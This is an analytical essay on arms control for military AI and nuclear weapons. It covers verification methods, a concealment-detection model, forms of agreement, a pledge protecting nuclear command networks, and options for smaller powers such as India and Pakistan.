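The organisation set up under the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty offers a different model. It collects data from more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world and shares them with every state that has signed, so a small country can examine the same signals as the United States. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe how the organisation uses machine learning to separate nuclear tests from earthquakes. The organisation combines data on vibrations in the ground, sound in the air and sea, and traces of radioactive material.

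The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, even though the treaty has never entered into force. A similar network could not monitor AI directly, because training runs and software updates produce nothing like the seismic waves that an underground explosion sends far beyond a country's borders.

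States might monitor the hardware with shared satellites. In 1978, at a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament, France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency. The agency would have begun by interpreting images from national satellites, then built its own receiving stations, and finally launched its own satellites. A group of UN experts judged the plan feasible. The United States and the Soviet Union, which already had the best reconnaissance satellites, opposed it, and the agency was never created.

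Such an agency would be easier to set up now. Allison and Herzog note that commercial satellites take sharp images every day and that thermal sensors can detect heat from reactors and enrichment plants. Software could compare those images and flag a new missile field or a large data centre, although a data centre's heat would not reveal what it is used for. The two leading states would still have little reason to give up their advantage, so smaller powers might have to begin with commercial images.

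The agency would also have to avoid helping one member find another's mobile launchers. It could release its images a day late. By then, a launcher could have driven hundreds of kilometres, but a silo or data centre would still be in the same place. The delay would not protect garrisons, bridges and other fixed sites that launchers use repeatedly. To protect those, the agency could keep the images to itself and report only whether it had found a violation, but members would then have to trust its analysts.

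### Checking warheads without revealing them

Inspectors verifying warheads face an extreme version of the trade-off, because they must confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one. Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. In one exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state and Britain sending the inspectors. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification has since brought together more than 25 states to develop methods. States without nuclear weapons can therefore help design the checks and may trust the results more.

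Kowitt and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, have built one possible verification instrument, which sends pulses of neutrons through an object. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, and faster neutrons reach the detector sooner. The instrument counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed periods after each pulse, so it can test for a particular isotope without recording the full absorption pattern.

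Inspectors would compare the count with one from a warhead they had good reason to think genuine, perhaps because they had chosen it at random from a deployed missile. The host would place a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. The foil would affect both measurements equally, so inspectors could compare them but not deduce the warhead's design.

The instrument contains no computer chip and about 500 ordinary electrical parts, each large enough to check individually. Only 15 of the parts handle the raw signal that might contain secrets. In the laboratory, the instrument matched plates of highly enriched uranium with each other and distinguished them from depleted uranium. Metal plates are much simpler than warheads, however. Kowitt and colleagues have also not yet worked out how both sides would certify the detector, power supply and cables, and somebody could replace a part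 during manufacture or shipping.

A similar comparison might work for some military software. Inspectors could record a hash, a short code calculated from a file, for the version of a drone's software that both states had approved. On a later visit, they could check that the drone still produced the same hash, without reading the program. A match would show that the software was the same, but not that it was safe. Inspectors would also need confidence that the drone was not repeating the old hash while running different software, and they could not compare software that the owner never declared.

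### The race between concealment and detection

AI will change the tools that states use for verification, as well as those they use for cheating. Allison and Herzog model this race for secret nuclear weapons programmes. They give the cheater's ability to hide a score P, which starts at 20, and the international community's ability to detect a score D, which starts at 50. The chance of detection is:

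0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(0.4(P − D)))

The chance starts at almost 100 per cent, falls to 55 per cent when the scores are equal, and can never drop below 10 per cent. Most of the change happens over a narrow range, with the chance falling from 89 per cent when detection is five points ahead to 21 per cent when concealment is five points ahead.

Allison and Herzog assume that commercial AI improves concealment smoothly, up to a maximum score of 120, while governments improve detection in occasional steps. In the ordinary case, detection gains five points after three years and four more after seven. With early investment, it gains 12, 10 and 10 points after one, three and six years, and the sensors become more reliable. The table shows the resulting chance of at least one undetected attempt to build nuclear weapons within ten years. In the last two columns, more states make the attempt once concealment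 is far ahead of detection.

| Initial doubling time for concealment | Ordinary detection | Early investment | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Early investment, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Below 1% | 16% | Below 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early investment almost removes the danger if concealment improves slowly, but does much less if AI advances very quickly. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the second case governments would have to restrict the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

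Allison and Herzog chose illustrative values for the scores, the ceiling and the size of each improvement, and they say that the model is not meant to predict anything. Part of the result follows directly from the assumption that concealment improves continuously while detection improves only in steps. The model concerns nuclear programmes, which need uranium or plutonium and large facilities, whereas a violation of a limit on military AI might leave no comparable trace.

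Allison and Herzog use a single detection score for the whole international community, but two rivals may have very different scores. Suppose the cheater's score is 20 and two states rely on their own sensors. A state with a detection score of 25 would have an 89 per cent chance of catching the cheater, while a state with a score of 15 would have a 21 per cent chance. If the cheater would lose 3 when caught, the first state could deter violations worth up to about 25, but the second could not deter one worth even 1. A shared monitoring system could raise the weaker state's score to match the stronger state's, but the stronger state would have to let its rival watch it more closely.

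## Agreements that could include smaller powers

In an agreement on military AI, the leading state wants to keep most of its advantage, while the lagging state wants either to be sure that its weapons would survive an attack or to catch up. Since neither can inspect much of the other's software, they need terms that both have reason to follow without close checks.

### Six forms of agreement

Equal limits seldom burden both sides equally, because the leading state may have to scrap equipment while its rival can keep building. A limit that nobody is close to is easier to accept. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that the United States, Russia and China could voluntarily observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might agree because, according to the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, it would probably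 stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. For the same reason, the limit would restrain China very little for now.

Fixed ratios between states' capabilities let the leading state keep its lead but stop the lead from growing. The lagging state has to publicly accept an inferior position, and both states have to agree on what to count, which is possible for satellites and launchers but not for software.

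A ban on a specific act, such as jamming a rival's warning satellites, doesn't restrict what equipment states can have. The leading state gives up an option that the lagging state may never have had. Inspectors can't check in advance whether a state will comply, so the victim usually learns of a violation when it happens.

Notification agreements require the least from states. Russia has agreements on advance notice of missile launches with both the United States and China, and India and Pakistan have had one for ballistic missile tests since 2005. China has rejected calls for new agreements of this kind, but the European Council on Foreign Relations notes that China voluntarily gave notice of its missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. States could also give notice of exercises with large numbers of autonomous drones. Notice of a software update would be much less useful, because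 nobody outside the country could check it.

A leading state could also share technology, such as software that helps a rival recognise a false alarm. This would also benefit the leading state, which might be the target of a missile launched in error. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points to past cooperation on permissive action links as a model for joint work on AI risks. These are coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a warhead without authority. A state can accept a lock from a rival more easily than warning software, because it can take the lock apart and copy the idea.

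Security guarantees are promises about how a state will use its lead. They may benefit the stronger side as well as the weaker one. If Horowitz is right that states confident in their second strike are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways, a guarantee that made Pakistan more confident would also make India safer.

| Form | What the leading state gives up | What the lagging state gains | Who must join | What needs verifying |
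|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | Anything above the limit | Parity, if it can afford to build up | Every rival of each member | Numbers of satellites, launchers or chips |
| Ratios | Further growth of its lead | A ceiling on the gap | The same, with a ratio for each | The same numbers, more exactly |
| Ban on specific acts | An option in a crisis or war | Protection from that act | Two rivals are enough to start | Who carried out an attack |
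| Notifications | Some secrecy | Fewer false alarms | Two rivals are enough to start | Whether events match the notices |
| Technology sharing | Sole use of a tool | Better warning or defence | One supplier and one recipient | That the tool has no hidden flaw |
| Security guarantees | Freedom to use its lead against a deterrent | Confidence in its second strike | The state whose lead causes the fear | Weapons programmes, and perhaps research |

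### Balance-of-power and sovereignty guarantees

Aarne and Petrie divide the assurances that states might give about AI into two kinds. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead of the others. A sovereignty guarantee lets a state get ahead but commits it not to threaten other states' independence, and in particular not to undermine their nuclear deterrents.

States could try to keep a balance by capping the size of AI models or the computing power used to train them. But better algorithms would still let states do more within the same caps, and a state with more chips could run more AI systems to look for such algorithms. Caps on what models can do would be tighter, but they require tests that a determined cheater cannot fool. States could instead share access to their best models, or merge their most advanced work into one international project. Aarne and Petrie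 also consider giving each bloc the power to disable much of the other's computing capacity. This veto would be meant to let a lagging state bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology, and they don't expect blocs to use it regularly.

A sovereignty guarantee is narrower. A state might promise not to build highly advanced missile defences, or promise to equip new autonomous weapons so that others could confirm they were only for defence. Aarne and Petrie count the second idea among the most speculative in their report.

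Leading states prefer a sovereignty guarantee because it lets them keep most of the economic benefits of their lead. Lagging states have reason to prefer a balance of power, because a guarantee can cover only dangers that people can foresee. A leading state may keep its word about missile defence and later discover some other way to disarm its rival. To rule that out, inspectors would have to monitor its entire research system. By the time of such a discovery, the lagging state may be too far behind in wealth and technology to insist on a better guarantee, so Aarne and Petrie think the lagging state may prefer to bargain early.

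Suppose the leading state would gain 10 by breaking a guarantee, and the lagging state could respond by inflicting a loss of 30. If the lead grows so fast that this loss shrinks by a third each year, it falls to 20 after one year, 13 after two and 9 after three. By then the leading state would gain more than it lost by breaking the guarantee, even if the lagging state were certain to notice the violation.

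Something similar happened to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their missile defences very small. Each could have answered a violation by building more missiles or defences of its own. When the United States announced in December 2001 that it would withdraw, Russia was much poorer than the Soviet Union had been. President Putin called the decision a mistake, and Russia responded by abandoning START II, which had never entered into force. The United States said it needed defences against other countries and terrorists, so Russia's weakness was at most part of the explanation.

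The preferences Aarne and Petrie describe fit China and Russia better than they fit Pakistan. Aarne and Petrie define a balance-of-power guarantee as one among "some set of major states", which probably would not include Pakistan. If the United States and China agreed to maintain a balance of power, India could still move further ahead of Pakistan. Even a ten-year sovereignty guarantee from India would be worth more to Pakistan than such an agreement. India would probably want a balance of power with China but offer Pakistan no more than a sovereignty guarantee.

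### Naval ratios

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known attempt to set unequal limits by treaty. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure. It accepted 60 per cent after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which would have helped them fight near Japan. American negotiators were also reading Japanese telegrams, so they knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

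A lagging state may accept having fewer weapons overall than its rival if it gets a concession in the region it cares about most. For example, Pakistan might tolerate a larger Indian missile force if India kept its short-range missiles away from the border.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers until a second treaty in 1930. If states agreed on a ratio for surveillance satellites, they would probably compete in drones and image-analysis software instead. Many Japanese officers also resented the naval ratio as a mark of inferiority, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

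### The test ban and the fissile material talks

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 treats every member alike, but it cannot enter into force until it is ratified by 44 named states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Nine of those ratifications are missing, seven of them from states with nuclear weapons. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

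The drafters wanted every state with a nuclear programme to join, but in practice they gave each of the 44 a veto. Even if each had been 98 per cent likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would have been only 41 per cent. India also resented the rule because it put pressure on a government that had already said it would not sign.

The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone has a better rule, which lets each state waive the treaty's demanding conditions for entry into force and be bound at once. An agreement on military AI could do the same and also let a member leave if a rival it had named did not join within, say, five years. India could then sign without waiting for China, and would not be bound indefinitely if China stayed out.

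Negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons have not begun. The Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate in 1995, but Pakistan has blocked the talks since 2009. Ahmad (2025), in *Statement by Permanent Representative of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva*, says that a ban on production alone would "perpetuate existing asymmetries" because it would leave out existing stocks large enough for thousands of new weapons. He calls such proposals cost-free for the states that make them.

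The same complaint could apply to a freeze on AI chips, but only if the lagging state expects to catch up. Suppose the leading state has 70 units of computing power and the lagging state has 10. If both would otherwise add 10 a year, the ratio would fall from 7:1 to 2:1 in five years, so a freeze would deny the lagging state most of that gain. If the leading state would instead add 70 a year, the ratio would stay the same and the gap would grow from 60 units to 360, so the lagging state would be better off with a freeze. The second case is closer to what has happened with chips since 2022. A lagging government may still refuse, because a freeze would make its position permanent and it may hope for a breakthrough.

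### India and Pakistan's list of nuclear installations

India and Pakistan have kept one modest agreement through several crises. In December 1988 they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. They have exchanged lists of these sites every 1 January since 1992, including in January 2026, eight months after Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases.

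The agreement has no inspections. Each government decides which sites to list. It may leave out a secret site, but that site is then unprotected. Both governments have the same duties and give up very little by keeping them, since neither would gain much by spreading radioactive material over a neighbouring country. The agreement does not cover launchers and command posts, which an attacker would most want to hit.

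Adding to such agreements has been harder. According to Ahmad, India and Pakistan last held formal talks on nuclear and conventional confidence-building measures in 2012. He blames India, which he says has grown bolder because it believes it has a military and technological advantage. Pakistan's offer of a "Strategic Restraint Regime" for the region remains open, but it would involve the kind of regional balance that India rejects.

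### A pledge not to attack nuclear command networks

All nine nuclear-armed states could pledge not to use AI-enabled cyber operations against each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Parts of this idea are old. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their missile warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1989 they agreed that their forces would not interfere with command networks in ways that could cause harm, but only in peacetime encounters with each other. Neither agreement covers the other seven states.

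The first difficulty is the term "AI-enabled". Malicious code does not reliably show whether a person or a model found the flaw it exploits, so a state caught breaking the pledge could deny that it had used AI. The pledge would be clearer if it covered all cyber operations.

States also disagree about what NC3 means. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to the software of command-and-control systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. Under the Chinese usage, an American warning satellite might fall outside the pledge. India and Pakistan avoid such arguments by exchanging lists of sites, but a list of command networks would help an enemy choose targets. A general definition, such as any system that carries nuclear warnings or launch orders, would reveal less. But it would also cover networks that serve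 conventional forces, and a state at war is unlikely to spare its enemy's army network because a launch order might pass through it. A pledge limited to purely nuclear systems would protect less but be more likely to survive the first days of a war.

Spying also complicates the pledge, because an intelligence service that can read messages on a network can often block them too. If the pledge prohibited only disruption, a state that found an intruder would still have to guess whether the intruder meant to spy or disrupt. If it prohibited any entry, the states with the best hackers would lose intelligence they value and would probably refuse to join.

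Detecting a breach means finding the intruder and working out who sent it. In 2019 the operator of India's Kudankulam nuclear power plant found malware on an office computer. Security researchers linked it to North Korean hackers, although Pakistan or China might have seemed more likely suspects. A careful investigation takes weeks, but AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning that Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other was responsible for an AI system's interference with a nuclear command network.

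Suppose a leading state has a 60 per cent chance of finding an intruder and, if it does, a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the sender. Its overall chance of identifying the sender is then 42 per cent. For a lagging state with chances of 20 and 50 per cent, the overall chance is only 10 per cent. The lagging state would therefore be less able to enforce the pledge, even though it needs the pledge more.

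The leading state's self-interest may be a better safeguard. A crisis might carry a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war in which ten warheads would reach the leading state, giving an expected 0.1 warheads. Hidden access to the rival's command network would cut the ten to five. But if the rival has a 30 per cent chance of finding the access and, if it does, a 5 per cent chance of firing in panic, the chance of war rises to 2.5 per cent and the expected number of warheads to 0.125. In this simple case, an intrusion that halves the damage is worthwhile only if it less than doubles the chance of war. A government confident that its hackers would stay hidden might still take the risk.

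The responses in the table are inferences from each state's forces and past positions.

| State | What it would gain | What it would give up | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Protection for a very large network | Options against North Korea and other small forces | Might agree with China; likely to oppose a UN text |
| China | Protection from American cyber forces | Options against American warning systems | Support in principle, argument over definitions |
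| Russia | Protection from American cyber forces | Options against NATO | Would want nuclear-weapon states to talk first |
| United Kingdom | Protection for its link to one submarine on patrol | Little, except a part in American operations | Probably the same as the United States |
| France | Protection for a small force | Little | Probably close to the United Kingdom |
| India | Protection from China | Options against Pakistan | Easier to persuade if the text is global |
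| Pakistan | Protection from India | Little | Support; has proposed a similar ban |
| Israel | Protection from future rivals | Options against future rivals | Cannot describe its own network without admitting that it has weapons |
| North Korea | Protection for its leader's orders | Use of one of its few advanced skills | Unlikely to trust an American promise |

Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, but careful wording could allow it to join an agreement. If each state promised not to interfere with "any state's" nuclear command, Israel could sign without saying whether it had one.

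In September 2015, the United States and China each promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye then recorded far fewer Chinese intrusions, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. An unverified cyber pledge may thus affect behaviour for a few years, or may only coincide with a change already under way.

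The members could strengthen enforcement by agreeing to answer questions about a suspected intrusion within an hour and to let a panel of technical experts examine the evidence afterwards. If India broke into Pakistan's network and the panel's findings led several states to impose sanctions, India would face a heavier penalty than Pakistan could impose alone. But Pakistan would have to show outsiders the part of its network that the intruder had entered. The pledge could also make a crisis worse, because a state that found an intruder despite the pledge might conclude that its rival was about to attack.

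### Narrower proposals

Su and colleagues, writing for SIPRI in October 2025, propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They consider it an achievable early step because nobody is thought to operate such a system yet. Russia would be the most likely to object, because of its Poseidon underwater drone. They add that, to prevent evasion, the ban might need to cover any platform able to carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. That would make the ban much more useful but also much harder to accept, because air forces that want large uncrewed aircraft for conventional war would have to prove that these could not carry a nuclear bomb.

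They also suggest rules of behaviour modelled on the 1989 agreement and on a 1972 agreement meant to prevent incidents at sea between the American and Soviet navies. The rules might cover the use of AI to track missile submarines. Because a captain can't keep his drones away from a submarine whose position is secret, such a rule would have to name areas of sea. That might suit Russia and China, which keep their missile submarines near home. Britain would be more reluctant, because a protected area would reveal roughly where its only submarine on patrol was.

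The proposal for hotlines on AI-related operations is the most practical one for India and Pakistan, which it mentions by name. The two armies already have a hotline, and used it to arrange the ceasefire in May 2025. Officers could also use it to report that a loitering munition had strayed, if both sides had agreed beforehand what such a message should contain.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, recommends starting with a broader process of regular talks under UN auspices, which could produce shared principles and then voluntary norms. States could also notify each other of some AI-enabled exercises and report accidents and near misses so that others could learn from them. All nine nuclear-armed states could take part as UN members, and training for countries with less expertise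 would give lagging states a reason to attend. But the United States objects to UN governance of military AI. Governments would also probably report near misses in logistics and training long before they admitted to any in their nuclear forces.

Kimball's proposals in his September 2026 Arms Control Association article are more demanding. He wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally to effective human control, and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Military officials would report regularly on AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check their practices. Regular reports seem feasible if each government can decide what to leave out. Independent audits would be fully subject to the transparency-security trade-off. Kimball also wants the major powers to agree that nuclear weapons serve only to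 deter nuclear attack. If smaller powers had to make the same commitment, Pakistan would have to give up the option of a nuclear response to a conventional invasion, so it would almost certainly refuse.

In November 2026, Perry World House launched a project to find measures that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept, while taking account of other nuclear powers' views. It has not yet published a list. It argues that people exaggerate two common objections to agreements, the speed of AI progress and the role of private companies. Armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement would not become obsolete immediately. Companies also publish some of their standards and tests, which governments could cite without revealing a secret programme. This second argument is most convincing for reliability tests and weaker for software that searches for launchers, since no company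 is likely to publish tests of such software.

### Starting with two, three or nine states

The United States and China have started with a new bilateral dialogue and incident channel. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these as confidence-building measures, which have no verification or enforcement and will not change the balance of AI power between the two countries. The European Council on Foreign Relations sees a chance for a three-way agreement with Russia on launch notices. It also suggests that China might set up a round-the-clock risk reduction centre like those in Washington and Moscow. The American centre helped reassure the Kremlin when US forces went on alert on 11 September 2001.

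A small group is much more likely to reach agreement. If each state has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a text, and decides independently, the chance that all of them accept it is 73 per cent for three states but only 39 per cent for nine. Nine states also form 36 pairs, and in several of these the two governments barely talk to each other.

An agreement among the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises is an intermediate option. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes unofficial meetings between experts from these countries from 2022 to 2024, during the full-scale war in Ukraine. The European Council on Foreign Relations thinks that including Britain and France might help to persuade China, although the two countries would be reluctant. But an agreement among the five would still leave out India and Pakistan, the only nuclear-armed neighbours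 to have bombed each other's bases in recent years.

Whether other states later join an agreement made by a few depends largely on its terms. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It needed only their three ratifications to take effect, and more than 100 states joined, among them India, Pakistan and Israel. France and China refused to join but later stopped testing in the atmosphere. The NPT has far more members, but it gives five states a status no other state can obtain, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. Other states might therefore join a pledge that Washington and Beijing drafted for themselves if it put the same duty on everyone, but probably not if it reserved the best AI for those two.

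India and Pakistan could extend their 1988 agreement without waiting for the larger powers, by covering cyberattacks on the listed nuclear sites and adding a few command facilities whose locations are already well known. This would address Pakistan's fears more directly than anything the United States and China are discussing. It would also avoid the regional balance that India dislikes, because neither country would have to count its weapons.

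Non-nuclear states already pay for much of the work on these questions. Germany funded the SIPRI study, Switzerland contributed to the five-power expert meetings, and Norway, South Korea and the Netherlands are among the countries that support the UN institute's research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Nuclear Risks*, published in September 2026, lists six further options for such governments, based on interviews with nuclear policy experts around the world. Non-nuclear states could also supply the experts for a panel on cyberattacks, since Pakistan might show Swiss or Brazilian engineers evidence that it would not show Indian ones.

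Some smaller powers have more direct influence. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Dutch and South Korean governments could ask for restraint in military AI in return for supplies, but they depend on the United States for protection, so they are unlikely to press it hard.

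Non-nuclear states can also hinder such agreements. Su and colleagues report that the United States dropped a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought wider support. Officials from some non-nuclear states had objected that the sentence might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Pakistan, India and the other nuclear-armed states could avoid this objection by promising one another to keep human control of nuclear weapons, without asking non-nuclear states to endorse the promise.
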